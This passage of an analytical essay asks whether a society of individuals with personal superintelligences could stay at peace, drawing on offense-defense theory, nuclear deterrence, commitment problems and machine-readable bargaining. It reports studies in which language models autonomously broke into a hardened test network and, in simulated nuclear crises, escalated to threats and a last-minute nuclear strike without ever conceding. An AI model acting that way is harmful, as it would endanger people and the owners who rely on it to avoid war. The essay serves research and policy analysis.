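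Part of the reason is that help came from states at Europe's edges and beyond. Britain was protected by the sea, Russia had vast territory to retreat into, and in the twentieth century the United States came in from another continent. A society that already includes everyone with serious power has nobody outside it to help. Even if such a society matched Europe's success, its ordinary members would have little reason to feel safe, since about 95 per cent of Europe's political units of 1500 were gone by 1900.

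The trend then reversed, and Europe has more than forty states today. Since 1945, states have rarely annexed other states entirely. Nuclear weapons, alliances and a widely shared rule against conquest probably contributed. The change is encouraging, but eighty years is short compared with the centuries it took Qin to win.

Smaller actors were not necessarily better at staying equal. Medieval Iceland had no king and a few dozen chieftaincies, but a handful of families eventually controlled nearly all of them.

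### What would help a balance last

This evidence suggests that people would have to work to keep power equal, though it doesn't show that equality must collapse. Keeping it would be easier if, for example, a machine stopped working when its owner died or lost it. Conquerors would then gain much less, and one successful attack would not give them the means for the next. But this would also weaken a reason to protect the weak. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, people protect them partly because they fear what a winner would do with the spoils.

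Sharing methods openly would help limit unequal growth, because people can copy only what they can see. Agreeing on how to divide the sun's energy and other unowned resources before anyone can reach them would also help. Equal shares of the solar system would limit how far anyone could pull ahead, even if some people used their shares better than others.

The most direct remedy is to move wealth from those who are ahead to those who are behind. If one fortune grows at 3 per cent a year and the others at 2, its owner would have to give up slightly less than 1 per cent of it each year to stay level with the others, which most rich people could easily afford. People could handle luck the same way, by pooling part of each year's gains and losses.

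When growth accelerates, the timing of redistribution matters far more than the rate. If the leader has 51 of 100 units of power, giving one to the other side makes them equal. Once the leader has 90, it would have to give up 40, and by then nobody may be strong enough to force the transfer.

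## Whether attack beats defence, and whether deterrence can make up for it

Someone who has pulled far ahead can take over only if the others cannot defend themselves. Nobody knows which weapons and defences people with superintelligences could build. But there is a theory of how such technology affects peace, some recent evidence about computers, and almost eighty years of experience with several states holding nuclear weapons, which nobody can reliably stop.

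### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis thought that two facts about technology do much to decide whether peaceful states can live side by side. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. The other is whether people can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Means of attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful people buy the same arms as aggressors and may do best by striking first | A mild security dilemma: everyone can be fairly safe at the same time |
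| **Means of attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed, though preparations for it give some warning | Doubly stable: only aggressors have a reason to buy weapons for attack |

Suppose each of the thousand owns drones that can either guard a house or burn one down. If one attacking drone usually beats two defenders, their world is doubly dangerous. If it takes three attackers to beat one defender, the same drones are much less worrying. Jervis thought most of history resembled the second case, because fortifications made attack difficult but usually came with armies that could also advance.

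The air filters in Buterin's programme are easy to tell from weapons, but an attack can still succeed if most germs get past them. The world is therefore doubly stable only if the filters work.

Jervis's example was the submarine. In the 1970s, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were little use for hunting other submarines. Each superpower could therefore build more of these missiles without threatening the other's ability to hit back. Land-based missiles could destroy each other, so each side had to worry about how many the other had.

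Beliefs about technology can matter as much as the technology. Jervis argues that Europe could have been doubly stable before the First World War, when strong defences could have protected even Germany, which had powerful enemies on two sides. But governments remembered Bismarck's quick victories, assumed that attack had the advantage and felt they had to move first. The thousand could easily make a similar mistake, since nobody would have seen their weapons used in a war.

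Telling attack from defence would be especially hard with a superintelligence, because the same machine could design both vaccines and plagues. Neighbours would learn more from what a person had built than from which machine they owned. Offensive realists, as Blagden (2021) describes them in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, consider even this kind of evidence unreliable, because aggressors have good reason to look peaceful.

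A bigger advantage for attack doesn't always make things worse. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is strong, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. The worst case is in between, where peace requires many weapons and wars are large. This is less comforting for individuals than for states, because a person who loses even a short war may die, whereas a population can survive its government's defeat.

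### What happens when both sides invest more

AI could multiply the effort of both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked which side gains when both invest more. One of their models deals with software.

Suppose a program has *N* hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. A flaw helps the attacker only if the defender has not found and repaired it. If the attacker spends *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, neither of them more than *N*, the attacker finds *A* flaws. The defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of these, so the attacker can expect to have

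*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. For a program with ten flaws, equal effort on both sides gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people who each find a few flaws will seldom find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender, who has by then repaired most of what the attacker could find.

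Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of armies. A small army leaves gaps in its lines that an attacker can break through, while a large enough army can cover the whole front. France's Maginot Line was strong, but it did not cover the Belgian border, and the German plan in 1940 exploited that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done noticeably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

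The pattern depends on defenders eventually being able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt they can in missile defence. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, and the ship fires one interceptor at each, which works 90 per cent of the time. On average, one missile gets through. If both sides fire a thousand, a hundred get through. The ship could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

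The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which would help the attacker. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap no more than chance would suggest, though more overlap would help the defender. The size of modern software also helps the attacker. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker still has about ten that the defender missed, and may need only one.

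Sharing repairs can make a much larger difference than searching harder. Suppose all thousand people use this program, and each person's machine finds a random 1 per cent of its flaws. If people repair only the flaws they find themselves, an attacker who knows ten flaws can expect 9.9 of them to work against any given neighbour. If the other 999 people pool their discoveries, they miss only about one flaw in 23,000, and the attacker can expect only 0.0004 of the ten to work.

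This is a better argument for Zuckerberg's claim about computer security than the one he gives, but it fails if most of the machines run on the same few AI models and miss the same flaws.

### Hacking in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence about attack comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no planted way in. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

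Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

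The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team probably matters most for the thousand, whose machines would monitor for attacks constantly. An attack that takes 15 hours gives defenders plenty of time to detect it, and they may need to notice only one step.

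Comparing the $168 attack with the five months the institute needed to design, build and secure the network can be misleading, because a network's owner can buy the same model. Running it against the network every week would cost about $8,700 a year, which is cheap for a company with anything worth stealing, though the owner would still have to repair whatever the model found.

Evidence from real attacks is less alarming. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks were fast, cheap and thorough, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools used were noisy enough to detect easily. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

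These findings are compatible, because most of the attackers the NCSC saw were not using the best AI against the best defences. Many combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that open models had matched the best closed ones from four months earlier. The AI Security Institute cautioned that this did not show whether open models would also match the big advances made since February. If they do, and the gap stays at four months, anyone could download a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by spring 2027.

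The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't always use AI the way attackers do. An attacker loses little if their agent breaks something by mistake, but a hospital's agent that wrongly shuts down a computer might stop an operation. Martin also reports a warning from David Chismon of the NCSC that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

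AI can already repair some software by itself. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Two months later, Google DeepMind said that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to public software in six months, and that people had checked each one.

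A software patch protects only the computers where it is installed. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. A personal superintelligence could presumably install patches within minutes, so the thousand might escape this problem, but people with old devices and no superintelligence would still face it.

All this fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where extra effort helps attackers most. It doesn't prove that extra effort will later help defenders more. The cheap repairs are encouraging, but AI now writes a great deal of new software, and each new program may have new flaws.

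### Germs and distance

Biology looks worse for defenders. In 2017, researchers in Canada announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail order for about $100,000. In 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned in *Science* that "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants. Nobody has made such bacteria, and the scientists asked researchers not to try.

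Vaccines may come too late. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December. A superintelligence might speed up testing and manufacture, but an attacker could release several diseases at once.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt expects thousands of people to become able to release new pandemics, but argues that societies can protect themselves. He recommends better masks and suits, early detection, and lamps that kill airborne germs. These defences don't require knowing in advance which germ is coming. If each infected person would normally infect six others, an outbreak shrinks once protection blocks more than five sixths of infections, which is demanding but possible. However, the equipment has to be in place before the attack, and lamps and air filters do nothing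 against a disease that spreads through food or insects.

The enormous distances possible in space protect people from germs, but they don't stop fast projectiles. A one-kilogram object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 108,000 tons of TNT, roughly seven Hiroshima bombs. If somebody launched it from the nearest star, just over four light years away, it would take about 42 years to arrive. Light from the launch would arrive after about four years, so anyone who saw it would have 38 years to move or put something in the object's way. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to less than six months.

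Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make war more dangerous, partly because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The commenter who gave defence an 80 per cent chance of being easier in space was thinking of the distances between stars. Both could be right, because planets are large and follow predictable paths, while a small settlement between the stars could move unannounced.

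### A society in which anyone can destroy anyone

Even when defence can't stop an attack, people may not attack because they expect punishment. The purest case is Kaplan's "unit veto" system, described in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), in which every actor can destroy any attacker but none can prevent its own destruction. No actor needs allies to deter an attack, and a small actor can be as safe as a large one. The system lasts only if all the actors are determined to resist threats and to retaliate if attacked.

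A unit veto would protect minorities from the majorities that can expel them in the gun model, because the victims could destroy their attackers in return. It may therefore help a balance last, but it is much less clear that it would give a stable peace, since a single mistake or furious person could start the killing.

Retaliation also does nothing for a victim who is already dead. Deterrence therefore works only if potential attackers believe that retaliation will happen anyway, out of anger or because a machine will carry it out.

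### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of the bomb

Waltz made the hopeful case in 1981, in an essay subtitled "More May Be Better". In a war without nuclear weapons, leaders can hope to win with losses they can bear, and they often misjudge their chances. With nuclear weapons, even a leader who misjudges nearly everything else can see that a war might destroy the country. Deterrence doesn't require equal forces, because a few surviving bombs are enough. Waltz expected new nuclear states to become cautious for the same reasons as the old ones.

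However, he favoured a slow spread and thought a rapid one would be worse. The thousand would all receive their weapons at about the same time, so they would not have years to learn each other's habits.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that the organisations that control the weapons often don't do what would be rational for the state. Military officers tend to favour striking first more than civilians do, and they may neglect the dull work of protecting weapons from attack. Complicated systems also fail in ways nobody planned for.

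Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at an American base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

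Much of Sagan's criticism would not apply to a person with an obedient superintelligence, who would have no rival departments or bored guards, and perhaps no bad wiring. But that person would also have no one like the officer who flashed his headlights to stop planes from taking off on a false alarm.

### The nuclear record

The best evidence for Waltz is that nine states have nuclear weapons and none has used them in war since 1945. The evidence for Sagan is how often people came close to using them. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a British research institute, documented 13 such cases.

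In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had partly been guessing. In January 1995, Russian radar operators identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to order a nuclear strike. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan.

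Some of these cases were probably less dangerous than they sound, because several people would still have had to agree to a launch, whereas each of the thousand could act alone.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented all fighting between nuclear-armed states. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999 and exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025. All three conflicts stayed limited.

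In 2009, Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear states were much less likely to fight a full war than other pairs of states, but more likely to have smaller clashes. In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out that earlier results implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, an estimate based on data that included no wars between nuclear states. Using more suitable methods, they found no significant difference in the risk of war between nuclear pairs and other pairs.

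The weapons may still have an effect. Even a large one could be hard to detect, because war between any two states is rare and few pairs of states have nuclear weapons.

Nuclear deterrence has been tested on far fewer pairs than a society of individuals would contain. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. Counted from the year the second member of each pair got the bomb, these pairs have gone roughly 1,500 pair-years without a nuclear war. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, so they would go through as many pair-years in a little over a day.

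The absence of nuclear war over 1,500 pair-years is statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as one in 500 for each pair. To keep the chance of any war among the thousand to 1 per cent a year, the average yearly risk for each pair could be no higher than about one in 50 million. Most pairs would have no quarrel, as Britain and France have none today. But even if each person had only five serious enemies, the yearly risk for each hostile pair could be no higher than about one in 250,000.

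### What deterrence needs

Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and still retaliate after the attack, and if the attacker has something to lose. Nuclear states have mostly met these conditions. A missile's launch point can usually be traced, submarines are hard to destroy, and governments want to stay in power.

Suppose a victim's machine has a test that always recognises the real attacker but also wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand. With nothing else to go on, a match is much stronger evidence when there are few suspects:

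| Number of actors | Chance that a matching suspect is guilty |
|---|---|
| 9 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |

In a society of a million, a victim could be 99 per cent sure who attacked only if the test wrongly matched no more than about one innocent person in 99 million. Other evidence, such as motives and purchases, would narrow the list, but an attacker could also leave false evidence. If Ben killed Clara and left evidence pointing to Anna, Clara's machines might kill Anna, which would remove two of Ben's rivals with one attack.

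Real investigations of this kind have been slow. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2008 it named another scientist, Bruce Ivins, as the culprit, after he had killed himself. A panel of the National Academies concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Superintelligent investigators would do better, although their job would be harder because the attackers would be superintelligent too.

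Preserving the ability to retaliate is easier than identifying the culprit with certainty. People could hide machines in the sea or in space, programmed to retaliate if their owners were killed. But if each machine falsely detects its owner's murder once in 10,000 years on average, a million of them will launch about a hundred mistaken revenge attacks a year.

Requiring two warning systems to agree would cut this to one mistake a century, but only if the systems never failed for the same reason. Delaying retaliation would also help. A well-hidden machine can safely take a month to check whether its owner is really dead and who did it, but one likely to be destroyed within minutes would have to strike before checking. Good hiding places therefore make deterrence safer as well as stronger.

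Punishment can't deter someone who has nothing they want to keep, so the rare destroyer fails the remaining condition for deterrence. Jillian Peterson and James Densley studied 172 mass shooters in the United States between 1966 and 2019. About 30 per cent were suicidal before the attack, and another 39 per cent became suicidal during it. The figures show that many killers don't expect or want to survive, though they don't show how many other people the threat of punishment stopped, because the study covered only those it failed to deter. An intent-aligned machine would follow such a person's instructions, as a Germanwings aircraft did in 2015 when its co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others.

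Deterrence will sometimes fail, so the death toll depends heavily on how much damage one attack can do. Suppose deterrence restrains all but one in 10,000 people each year. In a society of a million, that leaves a hundred attacks a year. If defences limit each attack to one death, the murder rate is a little under twice today's world average. If each attack kills 10,000 people, the whole population is dead by the end of the year.

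## Whether equals can make promises that hold

If neither shields nor the fear of retaliation makes the thousand safe, they could still agree to limit their weapons and leave each other alone. But no higher authority can enforce the agreement, so it will last only if everyone still wants to keep it, even if circumstances change.

### Fighting now for fear of next year

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how two sides can go to war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and both would prefer a deal. They fight because they can't both commit to keeping the deal, a problem that is worst when power shifts quickly.

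Suppose Anna and Ben share a mine that yields 100 units this year and 100 next year. If they fight, the winner gets the whole mine from then on, but the war destroys a tenth of its output. Ben has an 80 per cent chance of winning this year. Anna's machines are improving faster than his, so next year his chance will be only 20 per cent.

If Ben fights now, he can expect 0.8 × 180 = 144 units, which leaves Anna with an expected 36. Both would be better off if he took 100 this year and 50 next year. But next year Anna could expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 units from a fight, so she wouldn't settle for the 50 this deal leaves her. Ben can count on at most 28 next year. Even if Anna gives him all 100 units this year, waiting gets him only 128, so he attacks.

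If Ben's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, he could count on 46 units next year, bringing his total to 146, just enough to keep him from attacking. Slower change therefore makes promises easier to believe. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities for this reason, though the proposal concerns conflicts between humans and AI systems.

A long future makes the problem worse. Powell shows that if the benefits continue indefinitely and both sides are patient, the declining side fights when

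Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough, because one generous year counts for little against all the years that follow. If war destroys half, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat isn't enough.

A first-strike advantage has the same effect. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise Powell's argument, a side that doesn't strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent. They also complain that the existing theory of commitment problems explains why such a war starts, but not how fighting could solve the problem unless it destroys one of the sides. Most wars between states end with both states still there, but a war between two of the thousand might well destroy at least one of them.

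Better information wouldn't solve the problem either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Superintelligent advisers might keep the thousand from being overconfident, but they would also tell Ben, correctly, that this is his best year to attack.

Powell describes another route to war that requires no shift in power. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally strong and split 100 units a year, but each has to spend 15 on weapons to deter the other, which leaves each with 35. If a war would destroy a fifth of the output, the winner would have 80 units a year and nobody left to guard against. With even odds of winning, each can expect an average of 40 from fighting, which is more than the 35 from peace. Both would do better, with 45 each, if they cut their spending on weapons to 5, but each would need to know that the other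 had done so.

### What repetition can do

People who will meet again have a reason to keep their word. In the earlier example of raids, a person made 10 units a month if nobody raided, 13 by raiding a neighbour who stayed at home, and 8 if both raided. Game theorists call these payoffs the reward (*R*), the temptation (*T*) and the punishment (*P*). Suppose Anna and Ben each promise not to raid, and if either breaks the promise once, the other will raid every month from then on.

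Let *w* be the weight a person gives to next month compared with this one. It may be low because they are impatient, or because they doubt that there will be a next month. Keeping the promise is worth *R*/(1 − *w*), and breaking it is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

which is 3/5, or 0.6, in this case. With a weight of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 50 and breaking it 45. With a weight of 0.5, the figures are 20 and 21, so the promise fails.

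The formula assumes that the victim can still hit back. Suppose Ben kills Anna and takes her machines, which gives him 13 units this month and 12, instead of 8, in every later month. The required weight is then (13 − 10)/(13 − 12) = 3. Nobody can meet that requirement, because *w*, the weight a person gives next month relative to this one, has to be below 1. Patience even makes betrayal more attractive, because a patient person cares more about the extra units in later months.

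If the other 998 people punished Ben by raiding him until he had only 8 units a month, the required weight would return to 0.6. Repeated interaction can therefore deter people from murdering a neighbour if others find out and act, but it can't deter an attack that disarms everybody at once.

A known end date also destroys the incentive to keep a promise. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the final month, so both sides expect one. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the month before, and so on back to the start. Someone who is dying, or about to leave for another star, may be in this position.

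Schelling suggested dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that anyone who cheats on one step gains less than the remaining steps are worth. If Anna and Ben each have a hundred weapons and agree to scrap them all on the same day, and Ben cheats, he has a hundred and she has none. If they scrap one at a time and Ben cheats, he gets a lead of one weapon and Anna stops.

### Inspection

Small steps help only if Anna can see that Ben has taken his. The secret project that doubled Ben's power every month took just under eleven months to overtake everyone else combined, so a yearly inspection could come too late. If inspectors came every three months and had an even chance of finding the project each time, they would find it soon enough in seven cases out of eight. With the same chance at each visit, monthly inspections would miss it about once in a thousand cases.

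Nuclear rivals have kept arms control promises to each other, at least for a while. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, although treaties were only part of the reason. According to War on the Rocks, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

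The agreements have not lasted well. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* also lists treaties on observation flights and on conventional forces in Europe among those states have abandoned. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but Russia stopped taking part in its transparency process in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

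Biological weapons are a worse precedent. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection system, and after signing it the Soviet Union built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to show that a state is complying can also reveal enough to endanger its security. An inspector who confirms that someone has no hidden weapons may also learn where that person's shields are weak. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that small satellites and AI don't always make agreements easier, because they can improve espionage as well as monitoring.

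This trade-off would be especially hard with superintelligence, because a person's AI might contain every plan and secret they have, while a missile silo contains little except a missile. According to another article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on equal strength and shared vulnerability, which a race for a lasting AI monopoly may not offer. But the thousand start out equal, so their best chance of an agreement would be before anyone pulls ahead.

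### Monitoring that reveals little else

An inspection can sometimes answer a single question and reveal almost nothing more. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. Inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead and count how many reach each detector. If a genuine warhead would let 300 through at one spot and 700 at another, the owner secretly loads those detectors in advance with 700 and 300 counts. A genuine warhead then brings both totals to 1,000, so the inspectors see the same number at every detector, while a fake would produce uneven totals. To stop the owner from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which preloaded detectors to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on a warhead they already trust.

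The thousand might use a small program that examines Ben's machine, reports only whether it has found a violation, and then erases itself. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, and the program would miss any danger nobody had thought of. It would also accuse some innocent people. If each monthly check wrongly accused one person in a thousand, there would be about twelve false accusations a year. The accused might be able to clear themselves only by revealing the secrets the program was supposed to protect.

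### Machines that read each other's code

Two machines could also show each other how they will decide. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

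Suppose Anna and Ben let identical programs decide whether they raid each other. Each program keeps its owner at home if the other program is an exact copy and sends its owner raiding if it isn't. Both stay at home and each make 10 units. If Ben switches to a program that always raids, Anna's program detects the difference and sends her raiding too, so he gets 8. The promise holds even if they meet only once, because Anna's raid happens at the same time as Ben's. This could deter even an attack that would leave nobody to retaliate later.

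Exact copying is fragile, since one extra space in the code would set off the raids. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program called DupocBot, which cheats unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate if they search long enough for a proof, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. The statement "both programs cooperate" meets this condition, because the programs will cooperate if they find a proof of it. So a proof exists for them to find.

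Programs can also predict each other by simulation. To avoid an endless loop, each program might cooperate without running a simulation one time in ten, and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. This works for two players, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three, the simulations multiply. Each simulation would start 1.8 more on average, giving about 357 at the tenth level. With a thousand players, each would start about 899.

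Language models can already do some of this reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time. When models wrote programs to play against each other, the models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, programs that had more information about each other cooperated more.

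*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) warns that even the outcome of a single game between transparent programs can be hard to predict. For example, Duclaux and colleagues were the first to prove what happens when DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will cheat, and they did so only in 2026.

In practice, Anna would again need inspections to know that the code she reads controls Ben's weapons and that he has no others. Ben himself has no code for her to read, and his machine carries out his orders, so he could break his promise if he changed his mind. To make it binding, he would have to build a machine that won't carry out some of his future orders.

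### Making failure less costly

Some researchers try to limit the damage when bargaining fails, for example with the surrogate goals mentioned earlier. Suppose Anna threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Ben's business unless he leaves a market. If Ben has given his machine the surrogate goal of preventing her from burning $100, and the machine gives that goal the same weight as preventing the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is just as likely to work, but if the machine refuses and she carries it out, Ben loses nothing.

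*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports tests of language models on 101 threats. Just telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three prompts. The first has the model detect a surrogate threat, the second has it translate that into the ordinary threat, and the third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, has it decide how to respond.

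A surrogate goal protects Ben only if Anna believes that his machine has it. Even then, she may make the original threat, since she gains nothing by threatening the surrogate goal instead. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the machine could give in to original threats slightly less often, which would give her a reason to switch.

A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves both sides at least as well off however their dispute would have ended. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work one out for the game of Chicken, in which each side either dares or swerves:

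| Choices | Normal payoffs (Anna, Ben) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Anna dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Anna swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, Anna and Ben only write down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding contract turns what they wrote into real moves and payments. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so their incentives stay the same and they should choose as they would have anyway. They don't need to agree on who would have won.

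The extra value comes from Ben conceding completely, which gives Anna 8 and him nothing. He would never do this without a contract. If she writes "dare" and he writes "swerve", he concedes and she pays him 3. If both write "dare", they clash with probability 5 in 12 and otherwise both swerve.

The contract has to be binding, which is what the thousand find difficult to achieve. Anna and Ben might also disagree about which improvement to choose, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make the choice harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that can renegotiate when their first choices would lead to a bad outcome. Under certain assumptions, this renegotiation guarantees each side a minimum.

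### The race to commit first

The ability to bind oneself can also cause disaster. In normal Chicken, if Anna visibly locks her machine into daring, Ben does best to swerve, and she gets 5. But he could do the same to her. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) warns that agents who care only about consequences may want to commit themselves as soon as possible, and sometimes do so too early, with disastrous results.

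Suppose both sides swerve if neither has committed, and let *c* be the chance that Ben commits at the same moment as Anna. Committing is worth 5 − 14*c* to her and waiting is worth 3 − 2*c*, so she should commit if *c* is below one in six. If each side commits with a probability of one in six, they clash in one dispute out of 36. If every pair among the thousand had one such dispute, there would be almost 14,000 clashes.

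*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that each side not simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hopes to prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a rule that punishes excessive demands just enough to make them unprofitable. If Ben thinks that an even split of 100 units is fair and Anna demands 60, he accepts slightly less than five times out of six. On average she then gets slightly less than 50, so she gains nothing by being greedy. If she sincerely thinks that 60 is fair, they still usually reach a deal. But if the alternative to a deal is war, they would still go to war about one time in six, which is terrible.

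### How AI agents have behaved

The thousand would probably leave much of their bargaining to their machines. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and separately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Both sides used nuclear alerts, threats or something stronger in 95 per cent of the games, and threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. The models could make eight kinds of concession, but none ever made one, even when losing.

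Deadlines changed the models' behaviour as the theory of repeated games would suggest. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. A random accident in the simulation turned that attack into all-out war.

Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in more than the deadline. Every game had a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless. An owner who would rather lose a dispute than start a war could presumably tell an obedient machine that. Payne's results are more worrying for owners who tell a machine to protect their interests and let it decide how.

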